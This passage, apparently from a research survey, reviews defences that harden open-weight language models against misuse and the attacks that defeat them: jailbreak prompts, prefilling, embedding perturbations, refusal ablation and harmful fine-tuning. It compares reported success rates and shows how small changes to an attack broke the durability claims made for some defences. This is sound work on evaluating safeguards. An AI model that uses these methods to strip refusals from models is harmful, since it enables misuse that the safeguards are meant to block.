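**Circuit breakers.** Zou and colleagues use two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and for models that already refuse well it leaves out the requests that led to them, so that the model processes harmful text instead of refusing. The other contains ordinary conversations and some refusals. A frozen copy of the original model produces an activation h for each text, and the model in training produces h′. The training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

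harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))

ordinary text: ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The harmful-text term therefore turns the activations away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, while the other term holds ordinary activations in place. At the start, all the weight is on the harmful-text term, and by the end the two terms are weighted equally. After this training, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to become incoherent.

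Latent adversarial training (LAT), as described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024), alternates between two steps. For each harmful request, an optimiser finds a perturbation δ of limited length to the model's activations that makes a harmful answer more likely. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with δ in place. The perturbation applies only to the token positions of the request, and to several layers at once. The jailbreak-resistant models also received similar training on embeddings.

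**ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training).** *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) replaces the search for δ with refusal ablation. On a random share of the harmful requests, ReFAT subtracts the refusal direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every few steps. ReFAT needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary refusal training and the same number of backward passes, whereas LAT needs about eleven times as many of each.

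**Contrastive representation learning (CRL).** Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extend circuit breakers with a triplet loss, which compares distances among three activations:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

The loss reaches zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m, where a is the new activation. For harmful text, p is the average of the new activations for harmful text in the batch, and n is the original model's activation for the same text. For ordinary text, p is the original model's activation and n is the harmful average. Harmful activations end up close together and away from both their old positions and the ordinary activations. Circuit breakers have no term that separates harmful from ordinary activations. CRL also inserts a small attack module at a random layer to produce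 harmful activations that resemble benign ones, because a plain harmful request mostly leads to a refusal and so provides few harmful activations to train on.

These objectives prepare the model for unusual inputs or activations, but only with the weights as the developer left them. None includes a term for a change in the weights from W to W + ΔW. The resulting resistance may still survive fine-tuning, but the objectives give no particular reason to expect that it will.

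### The original results and the attacks that followed

Models trained to resist jailbreak prompts were much more resistant to the prompt attacks of 2024. The table gives the attacks' success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first for the ordinary model and then for the hardened one.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues) | 44.5% → 2.5% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
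| LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 19.7% → 0.9% | 8.9% → 3.3% | 48.8% → 6.8% |
| ReFAT (Yu and colleagues) | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | not reported |

Simko and colleagues report that CRL reduced attack success from 14% to 0% under a stronger variant of GCG, and from 29% to 5% under embedding attacks. The 14% and 29% figures appear to be for earlier defences of the same type, since Zou and colleagues measured 80.4% for an embedding attack on the ordinary model.

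The percentages are comparable only within a row. GCG's success on the same ordinary model ranges from 19.7% to 44.5% because the three teams used different requests, settings and graders. When Yu and colleagues attacked the LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 9.1% of requests and PAIR on 20.7%, several times the original figures. The original grader is very unlikely to have been too strict about what counted as harmful, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers it flagged were false positives.

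*Circuit Breakers* limits its claims to single-turn conversations, and most other defences of the time had also faced only single-turn attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that expert red-teamers who talked to models with four defences over several turns succeeded markedly more often than automated attacks did. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations. So "prompt-robust" describes how these models respond to automated single-turn attacks, and even there it depends on who does the testing.

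Zou and colleagues also attacked activations directly, and their results seemed to show that models gained resistance to both prompt and activation attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the success rate of an embedding attack from 80.4% to 9.6%, and that of an attack that shifts activations along refusal-related directions from 91.2% to 8.7%.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) overturned the embedding result in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to one of its settings. With a different optimiser and starting point, it succeeded on 51.7% of requests. When they also sampled 20 responses per request over the course of the attack, it succeeded on all of them. It also succeeded on all requests against the circuit-breaker version of Mistral-7B, for which the original figure was 15.7%.

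Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers. Their result therefore removes the evidence that circuit breakers are better than no defence against an unlimited embedding attack, but it doesn't show that they are worse. The researchers suggest using the attack as a sanity check: if a tester reports high resistance to unlimited perturbations, the tester's attack probably needs more work. Schwinn and Geisler did not repeat the attack on refusal-related directions, so the 8.7% figure from that attack has had no comparable check.

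### Ablating refusal in hardened models

Yu and colleagues ran refusal ablation on models hardened in several ways, using the same requests and graders as for their prompt attacks, so their results are some of the best available for comparing prompt attacks with an activation attack. Their version of ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests instead of to zero. The table shows the mean success rate of their four prompt attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks), calculated from their results, followed by the success rate of ablation.

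| Training | Llama-3-8B: prompts / ablation | Mistral-7B: prompts / ablation | Gemma-7B: prompts / ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.6% / 53.3% | 70.9% / 85.6% | 34.8% / 92.8% |
| Refusal examples only | 16.5% / 50.8% | 41.6% / 70.0% | 26.5% / 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 12.4% / 43.9% | 27.2% / 44.6% | not tested |
| Embedding perturbations | 9.2% / 36.5% | 27.0% / 67.2% | 12.0% / 64.4% |
| LAT | 9.0% / 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
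| ReFAT | 7.8% / 10.4% | 18.4% / 21.1% | 9.2% / 18.8% |

Resistance to jailbreak prompts carried over to ablation to some extent. Every hardened model resisted ablation better than the version without added training. On Llama-3-8B, ranking the six versions by prompt resistance and by ablation resistance gives fairly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A developer could have used the prompt results alone to guess, better than chance, which versions would resist ablation.

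The guess could still be badly wrong for a particular pair of models. LAT and ReFAT scored almost the same against prompts, at 9.0% and 7.8%, but ablation succeeded more than four times as often on the LAT model. On Mistral-7B, R2D2 and training on embedding perturbations tied against prompts but differed by over 20 points under ablation. On Gemma-7B, training on embedding perturbations did much better than training on refusal examples alone against prompts, but much worse under ablation.

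Success rates under jailbreak prompts do not carry over to ablation, except for ReFAT. On Llama-3-8B, LAT roughly halved the success rate of prompts but lowered that of ablation by only 8 points. ReFAT is the exception because its training included almost the same operation as the test. Yu and colleagues tested only the removal of a single direction, not newer versions of ablation that remove several. The result supports training against a known activation attack, but it gives little evidence on whether the model would withstand a different one.

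### Fine-tuning the hardened models

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues extended the test to fine-tuning, using the weights published by each defence's developers. The 21 models include the four kinds above and one made with TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Four of the nine attacks are benign and harmful fine-tuning, each with LoRA and with full updates. The other five are harmful fine-tuning in French, three forms of jailbreak-tuning (which adds a jailbreak to the harmful training examples) and an embedding attack.

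A fine-tuning attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings, so the researchers searched for good ones. They ran 40 trials for each model and fine-tuning attack, measuring the StrongREJECT score and the accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions after each trial. They reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials that met the utility constraint (a relative loss of accuracy of at most 10%). For a model that starts at 40% accuracy, the constraint allows a drop of 4 points, while the sampling error of a single accuracy score on 560 questions is about 2 points. A few trials were probably misclassified by chance, but this effect is too small to explain the main results.

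Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. CRL, which has some of the strongest results against jailbreak prompts of the four methods, averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL had each cut the success of GCG by half or more, but they made almost no difference to how often models refused requests after an attacker had fine-tuned them. After this tampering, the undefended model refused 10% of requests, and the models with these four defences refused between 9% and 13%. Only TAR raised the refusal rate substantially, to 38%, but its model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the other defended models all scored at least 40%. Part of this loss comes from answers in the wrong format. When a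 language model graded the answers instead of a simple pattern match, TAR scored 24%, still far below the others.

CRL's advantage over the undefended model disappeared between versions of the benchmark. In the abstract posted in February 2026, Hossain and colleagues called CRL, under the name Triplet, a leading defence. Its average score under malicious attacks was then 0.25 lower than the undefended model's 0.77. For the current version, the researchers used about 20 times as many harmful examples in direct fine-tuning and raised the share of harmful examples in jailbreak-tuning from 2% to 100%. They also made several other changes, so we cannot attribute the difference to any one of them, but an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to use the weaker attacks. Even in the first version, the worst attack on CRL scored within 0.01 of the worst attack on the undefended model.

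CRL may retain a small advantage, depending on the grader. The 0.85 figures come from a large language model that applied the StrongREJECT ratings. Hossain and colleagues also scored the answers with a small model trained to reproduce the overall score. With that grader, CRL scored 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. On either measure, the model complies with most harmful requests after tampering.

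The embedding attack did comparatively little damage to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which seems odd given Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate. Hossain and colleagues used settings from that earlier work instead of searching for settings for each model, because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. The scoring may also explain some of the gap. Schwinn and Geisler counted a request as broken if any of 20 responses was harmful, while StrongREJECT also takes the quality of the answer into account. Either way, a tester should not treat a mild result from an embedding attack as evidence about fine-tuning.

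### Scores before and after tampering

Under the worst attack, the StrongREJECT score of Mistral-7B-Instruct rises from 0.64 to 0.90. The base version starts at less than half the Instruct version's initial score, rises by at least 0.55, and ends almost level with it. Its lower initial score leaves more room for an increase but barely helps predict its score after the attack.

Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from each of several models before and after a LoRA attack. This sample is too small to give reliable rates, but it helps interpret the scores.

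| Model | Refusals before, out of 10 | Refusals after | Incoherent before | Incoherent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Base | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The base version of Mistral-7B refused only once before the attack. Its low score came largely from incoherent answers, and fine-tuning on harmful examples also taught it to answer questions properly. A low score before tampering can therefore reflect poor instruction-following as easily as a safeguard.

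The untampered score measures how a model responds to plain harmful requests, with no adversarial wording or search, so it doesn't show how well the model resists jailbreaks. A model can refuse most plain requests and still comply when attacked with a jailbreak. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of plain requests and with 44.5% under GCG. TamperBench reports no prompt attacks on the 21 models, so to compare prompt resistance with tamper resistance for the hardened models, we have to use prompt-attack results from the original papers, which used different requests and graders. That mismatch hardly matters for a difference as large as the one for CRL, but it would prevent any fine ranking of the four methods.

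### Opposite effects of chat training in Llama and Qwen

Hossain and colleagues found that after tampering, post-trained models in the Qwen3 family kept some advantage over their base versions, while the reverse was true in the Llama-3 family. One might expect an advantage in both, since refusals normally come from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. The scores below come from the small grader and are averages over malicious attacks.

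| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The difference has the same sign at every size within a family, so chance is a less likely explanation, although several of the gaps are small. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused somewhat more often than the base version (15% compared with 9%), and its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were nearly equal and only the quality of the answers differed. Both 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused 10% of the time, but the instruction-tuned one wrote slightly better harmful answers. Post-training had made it better at following instructions, and it kept this skill after tampering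 removed most of its refusals.

Meta gave the Llama models substantial safety training, while the details of Qwen's are unknown, so the amount of safety training does not offer a simple explanation. The conflict means that the training stage that most improves a model's prompt results can make its tampering results better or worse. The preliminary runs on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct included none of the defences above, so it is unknown whether hardening would hold up better in larger models.

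### Defences tuned against fine-tuning

Attackers can tune their settings, so defenders should be able to tune theirs too. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 tuning trials for each of two defences against fine-tuning. Booster trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning would have little effect. The other defence was a simplified version of TAR, in which the simulated attacker takes one training step instead of the original's 64. They scored each trial by how well the resulting model resisted a deliberately weakened attack, which used the settings that had worked best on the undefended model.

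The tuned defences made gains against this weakened attack, which suggests that poor settings explain part of such defences' bad reputation and that they can make a careless attack harder. The result is less reassuring about a determined attacker, because the defender had many tries against one fixed attack, whereas in practice the attacker can tune the attack against the published model.

In some of the checks that Hossain and colleagues ran on their own copies of these defences, the results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Booster cut Llama-2-7B's StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. This is a large relative reduction, but the undefended model scored only 0.18, so the attack was far weaker than those in the main benchmark. Their copy of the full TAR method lowered the average score over five attacks from the original TAR work only from 0.760 to 0.717.

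Other defences made models much less capable. CTRL, which rewrites training data into safer forms, lowered the score after a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.58 to 0.37. It also reduced the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama-3 8B models from about 40% to about 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The models mostly repeated an answer from the examples in the prompt. Plain fine-tuning on the same data mixture did the same damage, so the data or the settings are a more likely cause than the rewriting. A developer would still have to fix this before the model was worth releasing.

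### Whether the tests are fair to the defences

Researchers who work on these defences can object, mostly correctly, that several were never claimed to resist fine-tuning. Simko and colleagues say they aim to prevent harmful replies to any token or embedding input, and Hossain and colleagues, whose team includes Simko, describe CRL in the same way. Yu and colleagues present ReFAT as a defence against adversarial attacks on inputs, which it simulates through ablation. Sheshadri and colleagues do claim that LAT makes unlearned knowledge harder to relearn, but the model of theirs that TamperBench tested had been trained against jailbreaks.

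Circuit breakers are a less clear case. Zou and colleagues call the approach "attack-agnostic" and say that it removes a model's ability to produce harmful outputs rather than fixing individual vulnerabilities. If the ability were gone, an attacker would have to restore it, and doing so by fine-tuning should take real effort. Their description went further than their evidence, since their main results include no fine-tuning attack. The refusal rates in TamperBench also look like those of a model that still had the ability.

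CRL can be a good defence for a model behind a programming interface, where users control only the text, and still leave a downloaded copy as easy to fine-tune as the original. A developer who sees jailbreaks fail after this kind of training therefore has evidence only about the hosted model. The safest assumption is that the published weights, once fine-tuned, will behave like those of an undefended model of the same size.

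ReFAT is the one case where this conclusion might be too pessimistic about activation attacks. TamperBench's nine attacks do not include refusal ablation, which ReFAT's training was most likely to protect against. A ReFAT model might well resist standard abliteration by a hobbyist, but the hobbyist could switch to harmful fine-tuning, after which ReFAT models refused about as rarely as undefended ones.

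## Testing fine-tuning-resistant models with prefilling and refusal ablation

The models in the previous section resisted jailbreak prompts but not fine-tuning. Other researchers have built defences against fine-tuning, which they often treat as the worst-case attack on open-weight models. If attacks came in a fixed order of strength, a model that withstood fine-tuning would also withstand prefilling and refusal ablation, which involve no training. Two of these defences, TAR and SEAM, can be used to test this prediction.

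### How TAR and SEAM resist fine-tuning

TAR (tampering attack resistance) puts simulated attacks inside the training loop. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step they fine-tune a copy of it as an attacker would, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage. The training minimises

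λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the weights, E is the average over several kinds of simulated attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. L_retain keeps the model useful, by penalising errors on ordinary text and any shift in the activations that such text produces. An exact gradient would have to pass back through all 64 training steps of each simulated attack. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

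The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When it rewarded a high loss for the simulated attacker, the model learned to raise that loss sharply for the first few steps, and then the attack recovered. When it rewarded high entropy, with the attacked model's probability spread over many possible next tokens, the model eventually learned to hinder the whole attack. The version of TAR that protects refusals uses a loss that is low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

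TAR was much better at preventing the recovery of knowledge than at preserving refusals. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, average accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% with no defence. To test refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned each model in five ways and then gave it jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The accuracy and jailbreak figures are averages over attacks, but a real attacker would keep whichever attack worked best.

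SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute one gradient on harmful examples, g_a, and another on benign examples, g_b. They then minimise

L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, and the second trains the model to refuse. The third is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a training step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a, and the loss on benign text becomes approximately

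L_benign(θ) − η(g_a · g_b)

If the gradients oppose each other, their dot product is negative, so a step towards harmful answers raises the loss on ordinary text. This approximation holds only near the published weights. The unlearning term moves those weights further from ones that produce harmful answers, so an attacker needs more of these damaging steps.

In one test, Wang and colleagues used SEAM to train a Llama-2-7B model on half the categories in a set of harmful requests, then attacked it with the other half. Under the four stronger attacks, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to between 77% and 80%, while the SEAM model's stayed at 1.5% or below. The SEAM model's average score on general tests fell from about 51% before the attack to 27% under the strongest one. The mildest attack left the SEAM model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. Elsewhere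 in the paper, they count a model as compromised when its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its general score exceeds 30%, so the mildest attack narrowly succeeded by that rule.

Neither TAR's nor SEAM's training objective includes refusal ablation. Ablating the refusal direction r from a matrix W changes it by −r(rᵀW). This change has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA adapter could represent it exactly, and fine-tuning could in principle produce the ablated weights. But TAR and SEAM work by making it harder to reach harmful weights from the published ones through gradient-based training. Ablation computes a direction from averaged activations and removes it without any training steps, so it doesn't trigger SEAM's trap. TAR might still make ablation harder as a side effect, if it changed how the model represents harmful requests.

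### How small changes to the attack broke claims of durability

TAR and RepNoise did not reliably withstand even the attacks they were built to resist. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and TAR's developers had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the weights that both teams had released.

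To test RepNoise, Qi and colleagues reused the original code, data, settings and grader, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code had switched off shuffling, so every run of the attack was identical. They turned it on and ran the attack five times with different random seeds. They report that trying different seeds was enough to make both defences fail. Results also changed markedly when they ran the same attack with different training software, slightly altered the fine-tuning settings, or slightly changed the evaluation's prompt format.

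Randomness helps the attacker, who needs only one successful run. If a defence holds in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of five attempts will break it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer who reports a single run, or the average of several, will overestimate the protection.

Qi and colleagues ask developers to limit such claims the way safe ratings do. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands, and acknowledges that protection varied under LoRA-style fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues tested TAR in TamperBench, it preserved more refusals than any other defence, but the model had lost much of its general ability.

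Because they kept to the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers had claimed to resist, Qi and colleagues did not try attacks without training.

### Refusal ablation against TAR and SEAM

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a pretrained model already contains a great deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker often doesn't need to teach it anything. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of several small models and attacked them with refusal ablation and a single fixed prefill. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests.

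| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

With no attack, SEAM had the lowest rate of the three, at 2%, but ablation raised it to 73%, not far below the undefended model's 85%. On two other request sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, ablation succeeded on 96% and 93% of requests to the SEAM model, compared with 97% for the undefended model on both. TAR did much better than SEAM on BeaverTails. Prefilling raised the rate by only a few percentage points for any of the three.

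The TAR model had a lower rate, but it also scored 47.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM. Some of its apparent resistance may come from being less able to write useful answers in general. Ablation itself did little harm to any model's knowledge, as MMLU scores changed by at most 1.5 points in a check that applied one ablation setting to every input.

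TAR's resistance also varied between model families. Ablation raised the attack success rate from 5% to 76% on a small Gemma model, but the rate reached only 16% and 26% on Llama and Qwen models of similar size, respectively.

Kuo and colleagues got these results by training their own versions of the defences instead of using the weights that the developers released. For TAR, they simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, where the original used 64, to balance harmful compliance against needless refusals. They trained SEAM on a different dataset from the one Wang and colleagues used. A well-tuned original might have resisted ablation better, though neither objective gives a strong reason to expect this.

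### One attempt compared with ninety-six

For the ablation figures in the table above, Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time at three strengths, which gives 96 configurations for a model with 32 layers. They counted a request as broken if any configuration produced a harmful answer. The "no attack" column appears to be based on only one answer per request.

An attacker can try 96 configurations and keep the best answer, so the figures are reasonable estimates of the risk. They are less suitable for measuring how much the ablation contributed. If the SEAM model had a 2% chance of complying each time someone made a plain request, asking 96 times would succeed on 1 − 0.98⁹⁶, or 86%, of requests without any tampering. If it always complied with the same 2% of requests and never with the others, asking again would gain nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between, and finding out where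 would require an untampered baseline with the same number of attempts. Repeated attempts also give the automated judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

Kuo and colleagues provide a partial answer by repeating the test with fewer configurations, which they selected in advance on separate requests.

| Defence and requests | No attack | One configuration | Ten configurations | All 96 |
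|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

The finding about SEAM still holds. On BeaverTails, the success rate rose from 2% to 58% with one ablated model answering each request once, so the number of attempts cannot explain the increase. The 8% success rate on HarmBench probably reflects a badly chosen configuration, since five configurations were enough to reach 90%. For TAR on BeaverTails, however, a single configuration raised the rate by only one percentage point, so nearly all of the rise from 5% to 26% depended on many attempts.

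The HarmBench result for TAR is harder to interpret because the paper gives two values for what should be the same success rate after ablation, 33% in its main results and 77% in its comparison of attempts. With no attack, the TAR model complied with 29% of these requests, so ablation added either 4 or 48 percentage points. The higher value fits the rest of the data better, because five configurations chosen at random succeeded on 52% of requests, and the best of all 96 cannot be lower than that. Smaller conflicts include the success rate of ablation on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, which the paper gives as 23%, 38% and 43% in different places, perhaps because the researchers trained the model more than once.

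The choice of judge matters even more. Kuo and colleagues used a different automated judge in a later experiment on other BeaverTails requests. Ablation succeeded on 83% of requests to the TAR model, compared with 26% in the earlier experiment, and on 99% of requests to the undefended model. TAR lowered the success of ablation in both experiments, but it looks like a fairly good defence in the earlier one and a weak defence in the later one.

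### Whether the defended models resisted fine-tuning

We cannot learn whether resistance to fine-tuning carries over to ablation, or the reverse, from a model that fails under both. The later experiment runs both attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so we can check which defences worked as intended. It adds Vaccine, which trains a model to tolerate shifts in its embeddings, and ART, a defence against ablation proposed by Kuo and colleagues.

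| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

SEAM barely resisted fine-tuning here. The attack mixed a small share of harmful examples into benign data. When Wang and colleagues tried the same kind of attack with a fifth of the data harmful, their SEAM model had a harmfulness score of 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The two experiments used different base models, SEAM training data and measures, so the SEAM model tested here may have been a poor reproduction. Either way, its collapse under ablation is weak evidence about models that do resist fine-tuning.

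TAR and Vaccine provide better evidence. They cut the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 and 20 points, and they were also the most resistant to ablation among the defences without ART. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore carried over to ablation to some extent, as resistance to jailbreak prompts did in the tests by Yu and colleagues. But ablation still succeeded on about four requests in five, a rate that a developer who had seen only TAR's 50.4% under fine-tuning would have badly underestimated. The two columns don't compare the attacks fairly, because ablation may again have had many attempts per request where fine-tuning had one.

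*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about attacks that involve no training. It tests three models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into pretraining; and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, the only one of the three with a safeguard aimed specifically at fine-tuning. Refusal ablation substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, as did malicious system prompts combined with prefilling. Because the prompts and prefills were used together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

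### Why the prefilling results are probably too low

The small effect of prefilling in the tests by Kuo and colleagues may be due more to their prefill than to the defences. They used one generic phrase of agreement for every request and note that a better prefill might have a larger effect. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) compared 23 kinds of prefill across 50 models, using 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On six recent large models, generic agreement was among the least effective kinds, with an average success rate of 19.6%. Agreement that named the subject of the request averaged 47.1%, and the best kind averaged 73.7%.

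Struppek and colleagues also handle repeated attempts better. Each kind of prefill had five variants, so an attacker who used all of them had 115 attempts per request. They gave the unattacked models 115 attempts too, and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. Some models gave harmful answers without a prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 did so at least once for 83% of requests. Others refused nearly every request without a prefill, but the full set of prefills still succeeded on close to 100% of requests for every large model except Qwen3-Next Thinking, where it succeeded on 75%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

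How the attacker applied the prefill could matter as much as its wording. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Prefills in the reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests, while prefills that bypassed the reasoning succeeded on at least 99%. Bypassing the reasoning also lowered the model's performance in mathematics by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of prefill. That loss might disqualify the attack under a utility constraint like the one in TamperBench. A prefill written for this model succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered performance in mathematics by only 4.8 points.

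Struppek and colleagues did not test TAR or SEAM, so nobody knows how well these defences would resist stronger prefills. One result suggests that they could do badly. On the SEAM version of a small Qwen model, even the generic prefill used by Kuo and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 1% to 34%.

### Training against ablation

ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) has the same structure as TAR, with ablation as the simulated attack. At regular intervals during training, it computes a refusal direction for each layer and finds the layer where ablation does most to make harmful answers likely. It then minimises

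−log L_harm(θ′) + 2 · L_refuse(θ)

where θ′ is the ablated weights and L_harm is the model's loss on harmful answers. The first term makes the ablated model worse at producing such answers, and the second keeps the intact model refusing. As in TAR, the gradient at the attacked weights updates the original ones.

Kuo and colleagues summarise the improvement as 10 to 20 points. That roughly matches what ART added to existing defences on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, where it lowered the success rate of ablation from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. Without another defence, ART lowered the rate by more, from 93% to 49%. However, the model with ART alone refused 11% of harmless requests, while the original refused none. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation by 34 points but made no difference to fine-tuning. As with ReFAT, the test closely matched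 the training, so newer forms of ablation might still succeed.

Other defences against ablation have mixed results:

- *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes models on extended refusals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports refusal rates above 90% after ablation, where ordinary models lost 70 to 80 points.

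- Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to hide the refusal direction from anyone who tries to extract it. Refusal after ablation improved by 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and by 14.70 points on Gemma-2-9B, where the edit cost more in usefulness.
- *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) varies how refusals begin. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 points in a model trained with 8 different openings, and by up to 37.5 points with 16.
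- *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) removes every refusal direction found so far while training continues. It replaces h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q span those directions, so the model has to develop a new one.

The models given extended-refusal training had high refusal rates, but none stayed fully coherent after ablation, whereas the ordinary models did. SEAM is designed to have a similar effect under fine-tuning, leaving the attacker with a damaged model. Extended-refusal training protects against this form of ablation, but an attacker could look for another that does less damage.

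### Why fine-tuning is not the top of a ladder

A defence may lower the success rate of fine-tuning without lowering that of other attacks, so fine-tuning results may not be an upper bound on how often those attacks succeed. On the TAR version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning succeeded on 50.4% of requests and refusal ablation on 83%. Che and colleagues found that the success rate of fine-tuning was usually an upper bound on that of prompt attacks, but nearly all of their models had no effective protection against fine-tuning. The highest success rate in a set of attacks is guaranteed to be an upper bound only for the attacks in that set. Refusal ablation is one of the possible changes to a model's weights, but testers can only try a limited number of fine-tuning runs, and those runs don't include it.

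Whether prefilling or ablation works better also varies by model. With SEAM, ablation was far more effective than the generic prefill on Llama-3.1-8B (73% compared with 6%), but less effective on the small Qwen model (16% compared with 34%). Combining the attacks did not always help, and adding the prefill to ablation lowered the success rate on the SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B from 96% to 88% on AdvBench. Struppek and colleagues found a similar reversal in the quality of harmful answers. An automated judge preferred the prefilled model's answers to the ablated model's in 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss, but preferred the ablated model's in 85.8% and 92.2% of comparisons for two Qwen models.

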